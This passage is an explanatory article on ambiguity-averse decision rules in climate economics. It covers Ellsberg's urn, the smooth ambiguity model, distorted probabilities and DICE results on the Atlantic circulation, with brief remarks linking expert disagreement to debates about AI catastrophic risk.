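# Ambiguity-averse climate policy models and what they imply for catastrophic risk from AI

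## What does it mean for a climate policy model to be averse to ambiguity?

Ambiguity-averse climate policy models are economic models in which the planner dislikes not knowing which probabilities are right, as well as disliking risk. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses how much society spends on reducing greenhouse gas emissions (abatement). In most of climate economics, the planner follows expected utility theory. She assigns a probability to every possible outcome of a policy, multiplies it by the outcome's utility (a number for how good it is), adds up the results, and picks the policy with the highest total. During the 2000s, a few economists began to try other rules, under which scientists' disagreement about the probabilities itself affects the choice of policy. They wanted to learn whether that disagreement strengthens the case for abatement, and by how much. Similar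 arguments now appear in debates about catastrophic risk from AI, where experts' probabilities also differ widely.

In this literature, risk is uncertainty in which the probabilities are known or agreed on, as with a fair die. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, for instance because different studies or experts give different ones. "Model" can mean a large computer model of the economy and the climate, but decision theorists also use it for a single probability distribution, one candidate account of how likely each outcome is. *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics* (Berger and Marinacci, 2017) uses the decision theorists' sense, so its term "model uncertainty" means what others call ambiguity. The paper distinguishes this from the deeper worry that every candidate distribution is wrong, which economists address with a separate criterion called multiplier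 preferences.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard illustration of ambiguity is a thought experiment by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, which *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) sets out in full. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. She first chooses between a bet that pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the urn is red and one that pays 100 dollars if it is black. Then she chooses between a bet that pays on red or yellow and one that pays on black or yellow.

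People typically choose red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second, which are the bets with known probabilities. Red wins with probability exactly one third, while black could win with any probability from zero to two thirds. Black-or-yellow wins with probability exactly two thirds, while red-or-yellow could win with any probability from one third to one.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who follows expected utility and prefers the bet on red must think red more likely than black. The second pair of bets only adds yellow to each side, so someone who prefers black-or-yellow must think black more likely than red. Risk aversion cannot explain the choices either, because all four bets pay 100 dollars or nothing, and an expected-utility player will take the bet more likely to win, whatever their attitude to risk. The choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's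 sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two bets share should not affect the choice between them.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called this behaviour deliberate and orderly, and argued that a simple decision rule could describe it. Later experiments confirmed the pattern, with some qualifications that Machina and Siniscalchi review. The aversion shrinks considerably, but does not vanish, when subjects price each bet separately instead of comparing the bets side by side. In insurance experiments, which are closer to the climate problem, both buyers and sellers disliked ambiguity about unlikely losses, and disliked it less as the loss became more likely. These experiments do not establish whether a government should be averse to ambiguity.

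### How an integrated assessment model works

An integrated assessment model joins a model of economic growth to a simplified model of the climate, so that one calculation links spending today to harm a century or more from now. Economists use these models to compare abatement policies and to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The best known is William Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE). Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) used DICE in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, the study that made ambiguity aversion familiar in climate economics. In outline, their calculation has five steps.

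1. Output. Capital and labour produce the world's output. People save part of it, and the savings become capital for later periods.
2. Emissions. Production releases greenhouse gases, less whatever abatement removes. The policy is a number between 0 and 1 for each period, the emissions control rate. At a control rate of 0.3, only 70 percent of output contributes to emissions.
3. Warming. The gases build up in the atmosphere and raise the global temperature. How far it rises depends above all on the climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.
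4. Damages. A damage function turns warming into lost output. In the version that Millner and colleagues took as their base case, warming of T degrees Celsius leaves a fraction 1/(1 + 0.0028T²) of output intact. The loss is 1.7 percent at 2.5 degrees and 6.5 percent at 5 degrees.
5. Abatement cost. Reducing emissions uses up output as well, and does so at once. Whatever remains after damages and abatement goes to consumption and investment, and the next period begins.

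The planner adds up the utility of consumption over all periods, usually giving less weight to later ones. More abatement means less consumption now and smaller damages later, and she has to weigh these against each other.

These steps are deterministic, so once the economist fixes the savings rate, the control rates and a value for the climate sensitivity, DICE returns a single stream of consumption. To account for uncertainty about the sensitivity, she replaces its single value with a probability distribution. She runs DICE for many values of the sensitivity and computes the utility of each resulting stream. The average of these utilities, weighted by probability, is the policy's expected utility.

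Ambiguity also enters through the climate sensitivity, because climate science does not supply a single probability distribution for it. Millner and colleagues used 20 distributions, all published before 2010, which different research groups had estimated with different models and observations. The distributions disagree, and in the upper tail, where the dangerous values lie, they are poorly constrained by data and depend heavily on each group's initial assumptions. A given policy therefore has 20 expected utilities, one for each distribution.

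An expected-utility planner can handle this without any new theory. She gives each distribution a weight (Millner and colleagues weighted all 20 equally) and averages the expected utilities. This is mathematically the same as merging the 20 distributions into one and computing a single expected utility. She would therefore reach the same valuation whether the 20 studies all agreed on the merged distribution or contradicted each other. A planner who is averse to ambiguity treats these two situations differently.

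The damage function is also ambiguous, perhaps more so than the climate sensitivity, since nobody has observed an economy at 5 degrees of warming. Berger and Marinacci compare three damage curves that earlier researchers had fitted to the same 20 estimates of economic loss. At 3 degrees, the curves give average losses between 1.7 and 2.4 percent of world output. At 5 degrees, they give 7, 14 and 31 percent, almost entirely because the researchers chose different mathematical shapes for the curves.

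### The smooth ambiguity model

Most of the climate studies use a criterion that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, introduced. Let a stand for the level of abatement, and number the candidate probability distributions with m. Under distribution m the policy has expected utility EU_m(a), and the planner's degree of belief in that distribution is p_m. She values the policy at

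$$V(a) = \sum_m p_m\,\varphi\big(EU_m(a)\big)$$

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning that its slope gets flatter as expected utility rises, the planner is averse to ambiguity. The idea copies the usual treatment of risk one level up. A risk-averse person dislikes a spread of outcomes around a given average, and represents this with a concave utility function. A planner with a concave φ dislikes a spread of expected utilities across the candidate distributions.

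Machina and Siniscalchi apply the criterion to Ellsberg's urn. In their example, the player thinks there are either 60 black balls or none, with equal weight on each. The prize has utility 1, no prize has utility 0, and φ is the square root. The bet on red has expected utility one third in both cases, so its value is √(1/3), or 0.58. The bet on black has expected utility two thirds in one case and zero in the other, so its value is half of √(2/3), or 0.41. In the second pair of bets, red-or-yellow has value 0.79 and black-or-yellow has value 0.82. The player therefore chooses red and then black-or-yellow, as most people do.

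Klibanoff and colleagues stress that their criterion separates beliefs from tastes. The set of distributions and the weights p_m describe what the planner believes, and φ describes how much she minds the disagreement. An economist can therefore hold the science fixed, increase the aversion, and see how the policy changes, as the climate studies mostly do. The separation is less clean than it looks in the formula, because Klibanoff and colleagues derived it from preferences over bets on which distribution is true, and such bets are often impossible to observe. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that ordinary choices alone do not in general reveal φ and the weights separately. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the criterion a foundation in preferences over ordinary acts, and studied the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could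 eventually reveal the true distribution.

To find the best level of abatement, the planner sets the derivative of V to zero. By the chain rule,

$$\sum_m p_m\,\varphi'\big(EU_m(a)\big)\,\frac{dEU_m}{da} = 0$$

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Dividing through by the sum of all the terms p_nφ′(EU_n) changes nothing in the equation and turns the multipliers into weights that add up to one:

$$\hat p_m = \frac{p_m\,\varphi'(EU_m(a))}{\sum_n p_n\,\varphi'(EU_n(a))}$$

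The condition for the best policy is now the same as an expected-utility planner's, except that the adjusted weight p̂_m replaces p_m. The adjusted weight is proportional to p_m times the slope of φ at the distribution's expected utility. Because φ is concave, it is steepest at low values, so distributions with low expected utility gain weight. For example, if φ is the square root and two equally weighted distributions have expected utilities of 1 and 4, the slopes are in a ratio of two to one, and the pessimistic distribution gets a weight of two thirds.

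The planner cares more about an improvement under a distribution where expected utility would otherwise be low. She still considers the two distributions equally likely, so her beliefs have not become more pessimistic. The adjusted weights depend on the policy itself, because abatement changes the expected utilities. Extra weight on the pessimistic distributions leads to more abatement only if abatement does more good under them.

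If the planner has no aversion to ambiguity, the slope of φ is the same everywhere, the adjusted weights equal the original ones, and the criterion reduces to expected utility under the single merged distribution. As her aversion grows, weight shifts towards whichever distribution is worst for the policy in question. In the limit, only that distribution counts, and she follows maxmin expected utility, a criterion that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. For each policy, she finds the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, and she picks the policy for which this minimum is highest.

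Maxmin also accounts for Ellsberg's choices. If every mix of black and yellow balls is possible, the worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls, so that bet is worth 0, while a bet on red is worth one third. The worst case for a bet on red or yellow is an urn with no yellow balls, so that bet is worth one third, while a bet on black or yellow is worth two thirds. But maxmin ignores the weights the planner gives to the distributions, so a distribution to which she gives one chance in a thousand can determine the policy on its own if it is in the set. With 20 published distributions of climate sensitivity, the decision can rest on a single study.

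### The distorted probability

The effect of φ is easiest to see when experts disagree only about the probability of one catastrophe. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni analyse such a case in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*. A planner pays for abatement today, and later a climate catastrophe either happens, reducing consumption, or does not. At each level of abatement, the experts give different probabilities for the catastrophe. Berger and colleagues define the distorted probability as the single probability at which an expected-utility planner would reach the same valuation as the ambiguity-averse planner.

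A slightly different form of the criterion makes the degree of aversion easier to interpret. For each expert, the planner works out the certain amount of consumption that would be as good as the gamble the expert describes. She then applies a function h, which is more sharply curved than her utility function, to each of these amounts and averages the results. This is the smooth ambiguity model again, with φ equal to h applied to the inverse of the utility function.

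To derive the distorted probability, suppose that utility is the logarithm of consumption and that h(x) = x^(1−μ)/(1−μ), where μ measures relative aversion to model uncertainty. At μ = 1 the planner treats ambiguity exactly like risk. Let C be future consumption without the catastrophe, L the share of C that the catastrophe destroys, p_i the probability of catastrophe according to expert i, and w_i the weight on that expert.

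Under expert i, expected utility is ln C + p_i ln(1 − L), and the equivalent certain consumption is C(1 − L)^{p_i}. Applying h to this amount gives a constant times (1 − L)^{(1−μ)p_i}, which is the same as exp(k p_i) if

$$k = (\mu - 1)\times\big(-\ln(1-L)\big)$$

Averaging over the experts, inverting h and taking the logarithm gives the planner's valuation of the future,

$$\ln C - \frac{1}{\mu-1}\,\ln\sum_i w_i\,e^{k p_i}$$

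An expected-utility planner with a single probability p̂ would arrive at ln C + p̂ ln(1 − L). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p̂ gives

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\sum_i w_i\,e^{k p_i}$$

As k approaches zero, p̂ approaches the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, as under expected utility. As k grows, p̂ approaches the highest probability any expert gives, as under maxmin. For values of k in between, p̂ is above the average if the experts disagree and equal to their shared probability if they agree.

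Two equally credible experts might put the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent and 45 percent. An expected-utility planner would average the two and use 25 percent. The formula gives the following values for different degrees of aversion and sizes of loss.

| Share of consumption lost (L) | Aversion (μ) | k | Distorted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 20% | 20 | 4.2 | 33% |
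| 20% | 200 | 44.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 2 | 2.3 | 29% |
| 90% | 20 | 43.7 | 43% |

Berger and colleagues assume that the collapse of a major Atlantic ocean current would cause a loss of 20 percent. They take this figure from the average size of past economic disasters and call it rather speculative. The 90 percent loss is there for contrast.

The distorted probability describes how the planner values a policy as a whole. To evaluate a small change in abatement, she uses the adjusted weights from the previous derivation, which here are proportional to w_i exp(k p_i). These weights can be far more lopsided than the distorted probability suggests. With a loss of 20 percent and μ = 20, the distortion raises the probability only from 25 to 33 percent, but the planner gives the pessimistic expert about 84 percent of the weight when she evaluates one more unit of abatement.

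The constant k combines the planner's aversion to ambiguity with the size of the loss. In the table, a planner with μ = 20 who faces a 90 percent loss uses practically the same distorted probability as a planner with μ = 200 who faces a 20 percent loss. The size of the loss matters because it determines how much the experts' disagreement about the probability affects welfare. If the catastrophe would reduce consumption by 1 percent, the two experts' forecasts imply almost the same welfare, and μ = 20 gives a k of about 0.2 and a distorted probability within half a percentage point of the average. Knowing μ, which economists have trouble estimating anyway, is therefore of little help in predicting how cautious the planner will be unless we also know the size of the loss.

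## When does ambiguity aversion call for more abatement, and when for less?

Ambiguity aversion puts more weight on pessimistic distributions, which are usually the ones with severe warming. But it does not always call for more abatement, because in some realistic cases abatement does less good under these distributions than under the others.

### The condition on the models

Millner and colleagues turned this observation into a general result. It assumes that under every model, expected utility is a concave function of abatement, so that each further unit does less good than the one before. At any given level of abatement, the models can be ranked by expected utility and by the slope dEU/da, the good that one more unit would do. If the two rankings are opposite at every level of abatement (anti-comonotonic), so that the models with the lowest expected utility have the steepest slopes, then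 any increase in ambiguity aversion raises the optimal level of abatement. If the rankings are the same at every level (comonotonic), any increase lowers it.

This is because an ambiguity-averse planner dislikes a spread of expected utilities across models. When the rankings are opposite, expected utility rises faster with abatement in the models where it is lower, so abating more reduces the spread. When the rankings are the same, it rises faster in the models where it is already higher, so the planner can reduce the spread only by abating less.

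In the simplest example that Millner and colleagues give, there are two models. Under one, the climate does not respond to emissions, and abatement is a waste of money. Under the other, it does respond, and the damages take either a high value d_H or a low value d_L, in units of utility. Abatement raises the probability π(a) of the low value. If u₀ is utility today and Λ(a) the cost of abatement, the expected utilities are

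$$EU_1 = u_0 - \Lambda(a), \qquad EU_2 = u_0 - \Lambda(a) - d_H + \pi(a)(d_H - d_L)$$

The cost is the same under both models, so the difference between them is d_H − π(a)(d_H − d_L), which shrinks as abatement rises. An ambiguity-averse planner who is unsure whether emissions matter at all therefore abates more than an expected-utility planner with the same doubts.

The opposite case, in which ambiguity aversion calls for less abatement, would arise if the most pessimistic model were one in which most of the damage is already unavoidable. Expected utility and the benefit of abatement would both be low under that model. Millner and colleagues stress that which case holds is an empirical question. Possibly neither does, because their condition requires that no two curves cross and that the gap between neighbouring curves keeps narrowing (or keeps widening) across all levels of abatement.

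### An example with normal distributions

Their second example does not meet the condition, but it has an exact solution. Climate damage changes consumption by an amount x, which is usually negative. This change follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and an ambiguous mean. The planner's beliefs about that mean follow another normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation σ₀. Each unit of abatement removes a share b₁ of the damage and costs b₂, so with a units consumption is c₀ + (1 − b₁a)x − b₂a, and abatement of 1/b₁ removes the damage entirely. The expected benefit of one unit is −b₁m, which is positive because m is negative. The planner has constant absolute risk aversion A, and ξ measures her ambiguity aversion, with ξ = 0 for an expected-utility planner.

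With these assumptions, she maximises

$$c_0 + (1-b_1a)m - b_2a - \tfrac{A}{2}(1-b_1a)^2\left[\sigma^2 + (1+\xi)\sigma_0^2\right]$$

The first three terms are her average consumption. The last is a penalty for uncertainty, in which ambiguity aversion inflates the part of the variance that comes from not knowing the mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a^* = \frac{1}{b_1} - \frac{b_1m + b_2}{A\,b_1^2\left[\sigma^2 + (1+\xi)\sigma_0^2\right]}$$

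The effect of ξ depends on whether the expected benefit of abatement exceeds its cost. If the benefit is smaller than the cost, b₁m + b₂ is positive and a* lies below 1/b₁. Abatement then loses money on average, but the planner buys some as insurance, and she buys more if she is more averse to ambiguity. If the benefit is larger than the cost, each unit pays for itself on average, and a* lies above 1/b₁ because this linear example lets her keep abating after all the damage is removed. Abatement beyond 1/b₁ pays off only if the damage would have been severe, so ambiguity aversion makes her do less of it. If removing all the damage is the physical limit, she stops there however averse she is.

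In their 2010 working paper, Millner and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that ambiguity aversion raises abatement when expected benefits exceed costs and lowers it when they do not. The second term of their formula has a plus sign, which appears to be an error. With that sign, the planner stops short of full abatement when benefits exceed costs, even though full abatement would raise her average consumption and remove all the uncertainty. The error does not affect their general result. In the corrected example, ambiguity aversion still moves the planner towards the policy with the least disagreement about how well off people will be, which here is a = 1/b₁.

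### Preferences and evidence

In these examples the planner pays for abatement and benefits from it at the same time. In *Uncertainty, Learning and Ambiguity in Economic Models on Climate Policy*, Lange and Treich (2008) had already studied the effect of ambiguity on abatement in a simple two-period model. In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-Protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) used a one-period model to study how ambiguity aversion changes people's effort to prevent a loss. They assumed the models keep the same order at every level of effort, so that the experts' probability curves never cross. Berger and colleagues used two periods and looked for a condition that would allow the curves to cross. They found that two separate factors determine the direction of the effect.

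One is ambiguity prudence, a property of the planner's preferences. Just as a prudent household saves more when its future income becomes riskier, an ambiguity-prudent planner gives up more today when the future becomes more ambiguous. In the smooth ambiguity model, she is ambiguity-prudent if her absolute ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, falls as expected utility rises. Raising expected utility by the same amount under every model then benefits her by more than that amount, because it also makes her less averse to the remaining differences between models.

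Ambiguity aversion does not guarantee ambiguity prudence. Berger and colleagues consider a planner with constant relative risk aversion ρ and a constant, higher relative aversion to model uncertainty. She is ambiguity-prudent if ρ is below 1, neutral if ρ is 1 (logarithmic utility), and imprudent if ρ is above 1. Imprudence pushes her towards less abatement. The standard value of the corresponding parameter in the version of DICE they used is 1.45, which falls in the imprudent range.

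The other is a property of the evidence: whether model disagreement grows or shrinks as abatement rises. Berger and colleagues measure model disagreement by the variance, across experts, of the probability of catastrophe at a given level of abatement. If p is an expert's probability, the derivative of this variance is

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathrm{Var}(p) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(p,\frac{dp}{da}\right)$$

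The covariance is negative if the experts who think catastrophe most likely also think abatement reduces its probability the most. The condition that abatement shrinks disagreement is therefore a looser version of Millner and colleagues' condition, because it has to hold only on average across the experts, not for every pair of them. The table compares the results with those for an expected-utility planner who has the same beliefs.

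| Planner | Disagreement falls with abatement | Disagreement is constant | Disagreement rises with abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-prudent | More abatement | More abatement | Depends on the numbers |
| Neutral (logarithmic utility) | More abatement | The same | Less abatement |
| Opposite of prudent | Depends on the numbers | Less abatement | Less abatement |

In the numerical work of Berger and colleagues, the effect of ambiguity aversion on abatement depends mostly on the pattern of disagreement among experts and little on prudence. This is convenient, since economists can get evidence about this disagreement much more easily than about the third derivative of φ.

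The analysis above assumes that experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose they instead agree on the probability but disagree about the size of the loss. If the planner is ambiguity-prudent or neutral, ambiguity aversion then always increases abatement, because experts who expect a larger loss have lower expected utility and see a larger benefit in any given reduction of the probability.

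### Two programmes

In this example, two programmes cost the same and two experts have equal weight. The planner has logarithmic utility, so prudence has no effect, and the constant k in the formula for the distorted probability is 10. This corresponds to an aversion μ of about 46 if the catastrophe would destroy 20 percent of consumption, or about 5 if it would destroy 90 percent.

The experts disagree about the danger that programme A addresses. One thinks the programme would cut the probability of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the other thinks it would cut it from 40 percent to 10 percent. For programme B, both put the probability at 40 percent without the programme, but they disagree about whether it would work. One thinks it would cut the probability to 10 percent, and the other thinks the probability would stay at 40 percent.

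| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| First expert's probability | 2% → 1% | 40% → 10% |
| Second expert's probability | 40% → 10% | 40% → 40% |
| Average probability | 21% → 5.5% | 40% → 25% |
| Reduction in the average | 15.5 points | 15 points |
| Distorted probability | 33.3% → 6.5% | 40% → 33.6% |
| Reduction in the distorted probability | 26.8 points | 6.4 points |

An expected-utility planner goes by the averages and is almost indifferent between the programmes. The ambiguity-averse planner values each programme in proportion to how much it reduces the distorted probability, so A is worth about four times as much to her as B. Her aversion raises the value of A because the more worried expert expects it to do more good. A also narrows the gap between the experts' estimates from 38 points to 9. Programme B creates a disagreement about whether it works. If both experts had agreed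 that B would lower the probability from 40 to 25 percent, it would have been worth 15 points to her, but their disagreement removes more than half of that.

A maxmin planner considers only the most pessimistic expert's estimate. Programme A lowers the highest probability of catastrophe from 40 to 10 percent. Programme B leaves it at 40 percent, so the planner would pay nothing for it, even though one of her two experts thinks it would prevent most catastrophes. Ambiguity aversion can therefore favour or count against a given policy, for the climate or for AI, depending on whether the experts disagree about the danger or about the remedy.

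Flammer, Giroux and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, found something similar in green finance. Under fairly general conditions, there are always some projects that an investor would accept if the returns were merely risky but rejects because the returns are ambiguous, and none for which the reverse is true. Abatement is also an investment, so ambiguity about its returns counts against it for the same reason.

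The variance is an exact guide to the direction of the effect only when there are two experts. Berger and colleagues state their result for any number, but their proof assumes that a covariance keeps its sign when one of the two variables is transformed by a curved function, which need not be true with three or more experts. Suppose that three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 5, 50 and 90 percent, and that a programme changes these to 5, 20 and 80 percent. The variance falls, and the average probability falls by 13.3 points. But with k = 10, the distorted probability falls by only 10.2 points, from 79.2 to 69.0 percent, so ambiguity aversion weakens the case for the programme. This happens because most of the improvement is in the middle expert's forecast, while the planner gives most weight to the most pessimistic expert. The stricter condition, that a more pessimistic expert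 always credits the programme with a larger effect, avoids this problem.

### Ambiguity about the cost of abatement

Abatement may also turn out to be more expensive than expected. If models differ on its cost, their predictions are the same when there is no abatement, because nobody spends anything, and diverge as the planner abates more. The models in which abatement is expensive have the lowest expected utility, and another unit of abatement also does the least good in them. Ranking the models by expected utility therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the benefit of another unit, so ambiguity aversion lowers abatement.

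Liu, Wang and Zhang put three kinds of ambiguity into one smooth ambiguity model and varied them separately. According to *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary of the study by its publisher, KeAi, the optimal policy without ambiguity cuts emissions to 51.5 percent below business as usual. This costs 0.8 percent of output, and the remaining climate damage is about 1.5 percent. With an ambiguity aversion of 10 on the study's scale, the optimal cut depends on what is ambiguous.

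| What is ambiguous | Optimal cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.9% |
| Abatement cost | 48.8% |

The corresponding figure for ambiguity about economic damage is 54.1 percent. Ambiguities about climate sensitivity and damage push in the same direction, so they have a stronger effect together, while those about damage and abatement cost partly cancel. These are numerical illustrations from a stylised model, so the signs of the effects are more informative than their sizes. A study that makes only the climate ambiguous, as Millner and colleagues mostly did, will tend to find that ambiguity aversion favours abatement, because it leaves out ambiguity about abatement cost, which pushes the other way.

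A study using DICE, summarised by the French business school EDHEC (2023), supports a similar conclusion. It considers a policymaker who does not know the model's true parameters and, for political reasons, cannot choose the optimal policy. Her best available policy depends strongly on which part of the model is most uncertain. If that is the cost of abatement or the growth rate of the economy, a gradual increase in abatement does better than a steep one. Replacing expected utility with other decision criteria hardly changes the result.

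### The chance of a tipping point, and life after it

In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) model catastrophes as tipping points, which are irreversible changes in the climate that occur once the temperature crosses an unknown threshold. After tipping, for example, a given amount of carbon dioxide causes more warming than before. The planner can still choose her emissions afterwards, so her earlier choices affect both the chance of tipping and the size of the loss.

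Let h be the probability of tipping between this year and the next, which economists call the hazard. V₀ is welfare from next year on if the climate has not tipped, and V₁ is welfare if it has. A function f, which is concave if the planner is ambiguity-averse, turns these into a single value for the future:

$$V_{\text{eff}} = f^{-1}\big[(1-h)\,f(V_0) + h\,f(V_1)\big]$$

The planner uses a single hazard rate, not estimates from a panel of experts. She trusts this rate less than she trusts the probabilities of ordinary weather fluctuations, and the concavity of f expresses her extra dislike of relying on it. Disagreement among models therefore cannot determine whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers abatement, and Lemoine and Traeger trace the effect through two channels.

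The first channel is the probability of tipping. Another tonne of emissions raises the temperature and with it the hazard, and the harm is the rise in the hazard times the welfare loss V₀ − V₁. Ambiguity aversion multiplies this harm by

$$\frac{f(V_0)-f(V_1)}{(V_0-V_1)\,f'(V_{\text{eff}})}$$

The multiplier is above one if the hazard is low and below one if it is high. If f is the logarithm and tipping would halve welfare, the multiplier is 1.38 at a hazard of 1 percent, passes one at about 47 percent, and falls to 0.74 at 90 percent. When tipping is nearly certain, money spent on prevention mostly leaves the planner poorer in the tipped world, where she needs it most, so she would rather keep it. In the climate model, the hazard in any one year is small, so ambiguity aversion always strengthens this channel. The same formula would give a smaller multiplier, possibly below one, for a single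 decision that settled the chance of tipping over a whole century.

The second channel is the damage that emissions do before and after tipping, with the hazard held fixed. If another tonne does more harm in a tipped climate than in an untipped one, the possibility of tipping is a reason to emit less. Ambiguity aversion gives more weight to the harm after tipping, but less to the harm in the untipped world, where welfare is higher. Because tipping is unlikely in any one year, most of the expected harm is in the untipped world, and in the climate simulations the reduced weight on that harm often has the larger effect. This channel can therefore lower the optimal carbon tax. The first channel is stronger, so on balance ambiguity aversion raises the tax slightly.

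### Other decision criteria

Under other criteria too, whether ambiguity aversion calls for more or less abatement depends on the structure of the problem. Etner, Jeleva and Raffin (2017), in *Climate Policy*, used alpha-maxmin, a version of maxmin in which the planner gives a weight α to the worst scenario and 1 − α to the best. She mitigates by setting a carbon tax, which shifts the probabilities towards better environmental quality. She can return the revenue to households or spend part of it on adaptation, which improves environmental quality by the same amount in every state.

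*Climate policy*, the version in the journal *Economic Theory*, shows that mitigation and adaptation both rise with α, but for different reasons. The proof for mitigation assumes that a higher tax improves the odds more in the worst scenario than in the best. This is Millner and colleagues' condition in another form, and the paper derives it from the usual premise that abatement costs rise ever more steeply with pollution. The result for adaptation does not need this assumption, because an improvement in environmental quality is worth more when quality is low, as it more often is in the worst scenario.

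Greater risk aversion has the opposite effect in this model and reduces both mitigation and adaptation. This is partly because the parameter that makes the planner more averse to environmental risk also lowers the value of an additional unit of environmental quality relative to consumption, so she has less reason to pay for it.

A planner can also judge policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one she could have chosen had she known the right model. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), policies that limit regret cut emissions faster and keep warming lower than the policy that is best when all models are equally likely. This is because uncertainty about damages and about future population, economic growth and emissions means that abating too little can lead to much larger regret than abating too much.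 In the 2023 DICE study that EDHEC summarises, uncertainty about growth favoured a gradual start instead. Besides using a different decision criterion, that study compared schedules open to a politically constrained policymaker, while the 2026 study also solved for optimal policies. Whether uncertainty about growth calls for faster or slower abatement is not yet settled.

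## How much does optimal abatement rise in the numerical models?

In models that solve for the best policy, smooth ambiguity aversion usually raises abatement, but not by much. Two of the studies in this section measure both how much a possible catastrophe affects an ordinary expected-utility planner and how much ambiguity aversion adds. In both, the catastrophe's effect is several times larger. All the studies that solve for the best policy use versions of DICE in which the planner chooses emissions, whereas Millner and colleagues valued emissions paths they had fixed in advance.

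### A possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Berger and colleagues took their probabilities of catastrophe from interviews with twelve leading climate scientists, published by Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues in 2007. The interviews were about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a major ocean current that carries heat from the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere to the North Atlantic. For several amounts of warming by 2100, the scientists gave the probability that the current would collapse or that its collapse would become unavoidable. A collapse meant losing more than 90 percent of its present strength.

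One expert did not answer this question, and three put the probability at zero whatever the warming. The other eight disagreed widely. At 2 degrees of warming above the 2000 level, four gave a probability of at least 5 percent. At 4 degrees, three gave at least 40 percent. At 6 degrees, six gave at least 10 percent, including four who gave at least 50 percent and two who gave 90 percent. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, though some researchers have since argued that the danger is greater.

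Berger and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers and gave all the experts equal weight. The variance of the experts' probabilities grows with warming, so ambiguity aversion should favour more abatement. The equal weights are a convenience, and Zickfeld and colleagues themselves warned that an outlier might be right and that the experts who agreed might all be wrong.

These curves were then put into DICE. The planner learns nothing about which expert is right until 2100, when she finds out whether the collapse has happened. If it has, the world loses 20 percent of baseline GDP in every later year, on top of the ordinary damages in DICE, which are 5.4 percent of GDP at 4.5 degrees. Her aversion to risk (ρ) and her aversion to model uncertainty (μ) are separate from her willingness to shift consumption between periods, so changing ρ or μ does not change the discount rate.

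Without a catastrophe, the optimal policy in standard DICE allows emissions of 3,813 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2010 and 2100. Under this policy, warming reaches 3.1 degrees in 2100, and the social cost of carbon in 2015 is $17.7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the table below, additional abatement is the percentage by which the planner cuts total emissions below 3,813 billion tonnes.

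| Risk aversion (ρ) | Model-uncertainty aversion (μ) | Attitude to ambiguity | Additional abatement | Social cost of carbon, 2015 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neutral | 13.4% | $20.4 | 2.91°C |
| 1 | 1 | Neutral | 15.3% | $20.8 | 2.89°C |
| 1 | 10 | Averse | 18.8% | $21.5 | 2.84°C |
| 4 | 0 | Seeking | 20.1% | $21.8 | 2.82°C |
| 4 | 10 | Averse | 26.6% | $23.2 | 2.73°C |
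| 10 | 1 | Seeking | 32.2% | $24.4 | 2.65°C |
| 10 | 10 | Neutral | 42.4% | $27.0 | 2.50°C |

The planner in the first row is neutral toward both risk and ambiguity, and counting the catastrophe at its expected cost leads her to abate 13.4 percent more. At a risk aversion of 1, raising μ from 1 to 10 increases the additional abatement from 15.3 to 18.8 percent. Total emissions fall by about 4 percent (from 3,230 to 3,096 billion tonnes), the social cost of carbon rises by 70 cents, and the world ends up 0.05 degrees cooler.

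The third column matters because a planner is neutral towards ambiguity when μ equals ρ, not when μ is zero. If μ is below ρ, she minds disagreement between experts less than she minds ordinary risk. Several of Berger and colleagues' comparisons start from μ = 0, so they overstate the effect of ambiguity aversion. At a risk aversion of 4, moving from μ = 0 to μ = 10 raises additional abatement by 6.5 percentage points. The neutral planner, with μ = 4, already abates 23 percent more than the benchmark, so only 3.6 of those points come from ambiguity aversion. The largest increase in the table, from 32.2 to 42.4 percent at a risk aversion of 10, involves no ambiguity aversion, because the planner is only neutral when μ reaches 10.

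Berger and colleagues also estimate that aversion to model uncertainty has between a quarter and half the effect of risk aversion. This comparison has the same difficulty, since raising ρ alone makes an ambiguity-neutral planner ambiguity-seeking. The direction of the result is still clear, because at a risk aversion of 4 the planner abates more even though she is ambiguity-imprudent, which by itself would make her abate less.

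The formula for the distorted probability helps to explain why the rise is so small. If k is not too large, the formula is approximately

$$\hat p \approx \bar p + \frac{k}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

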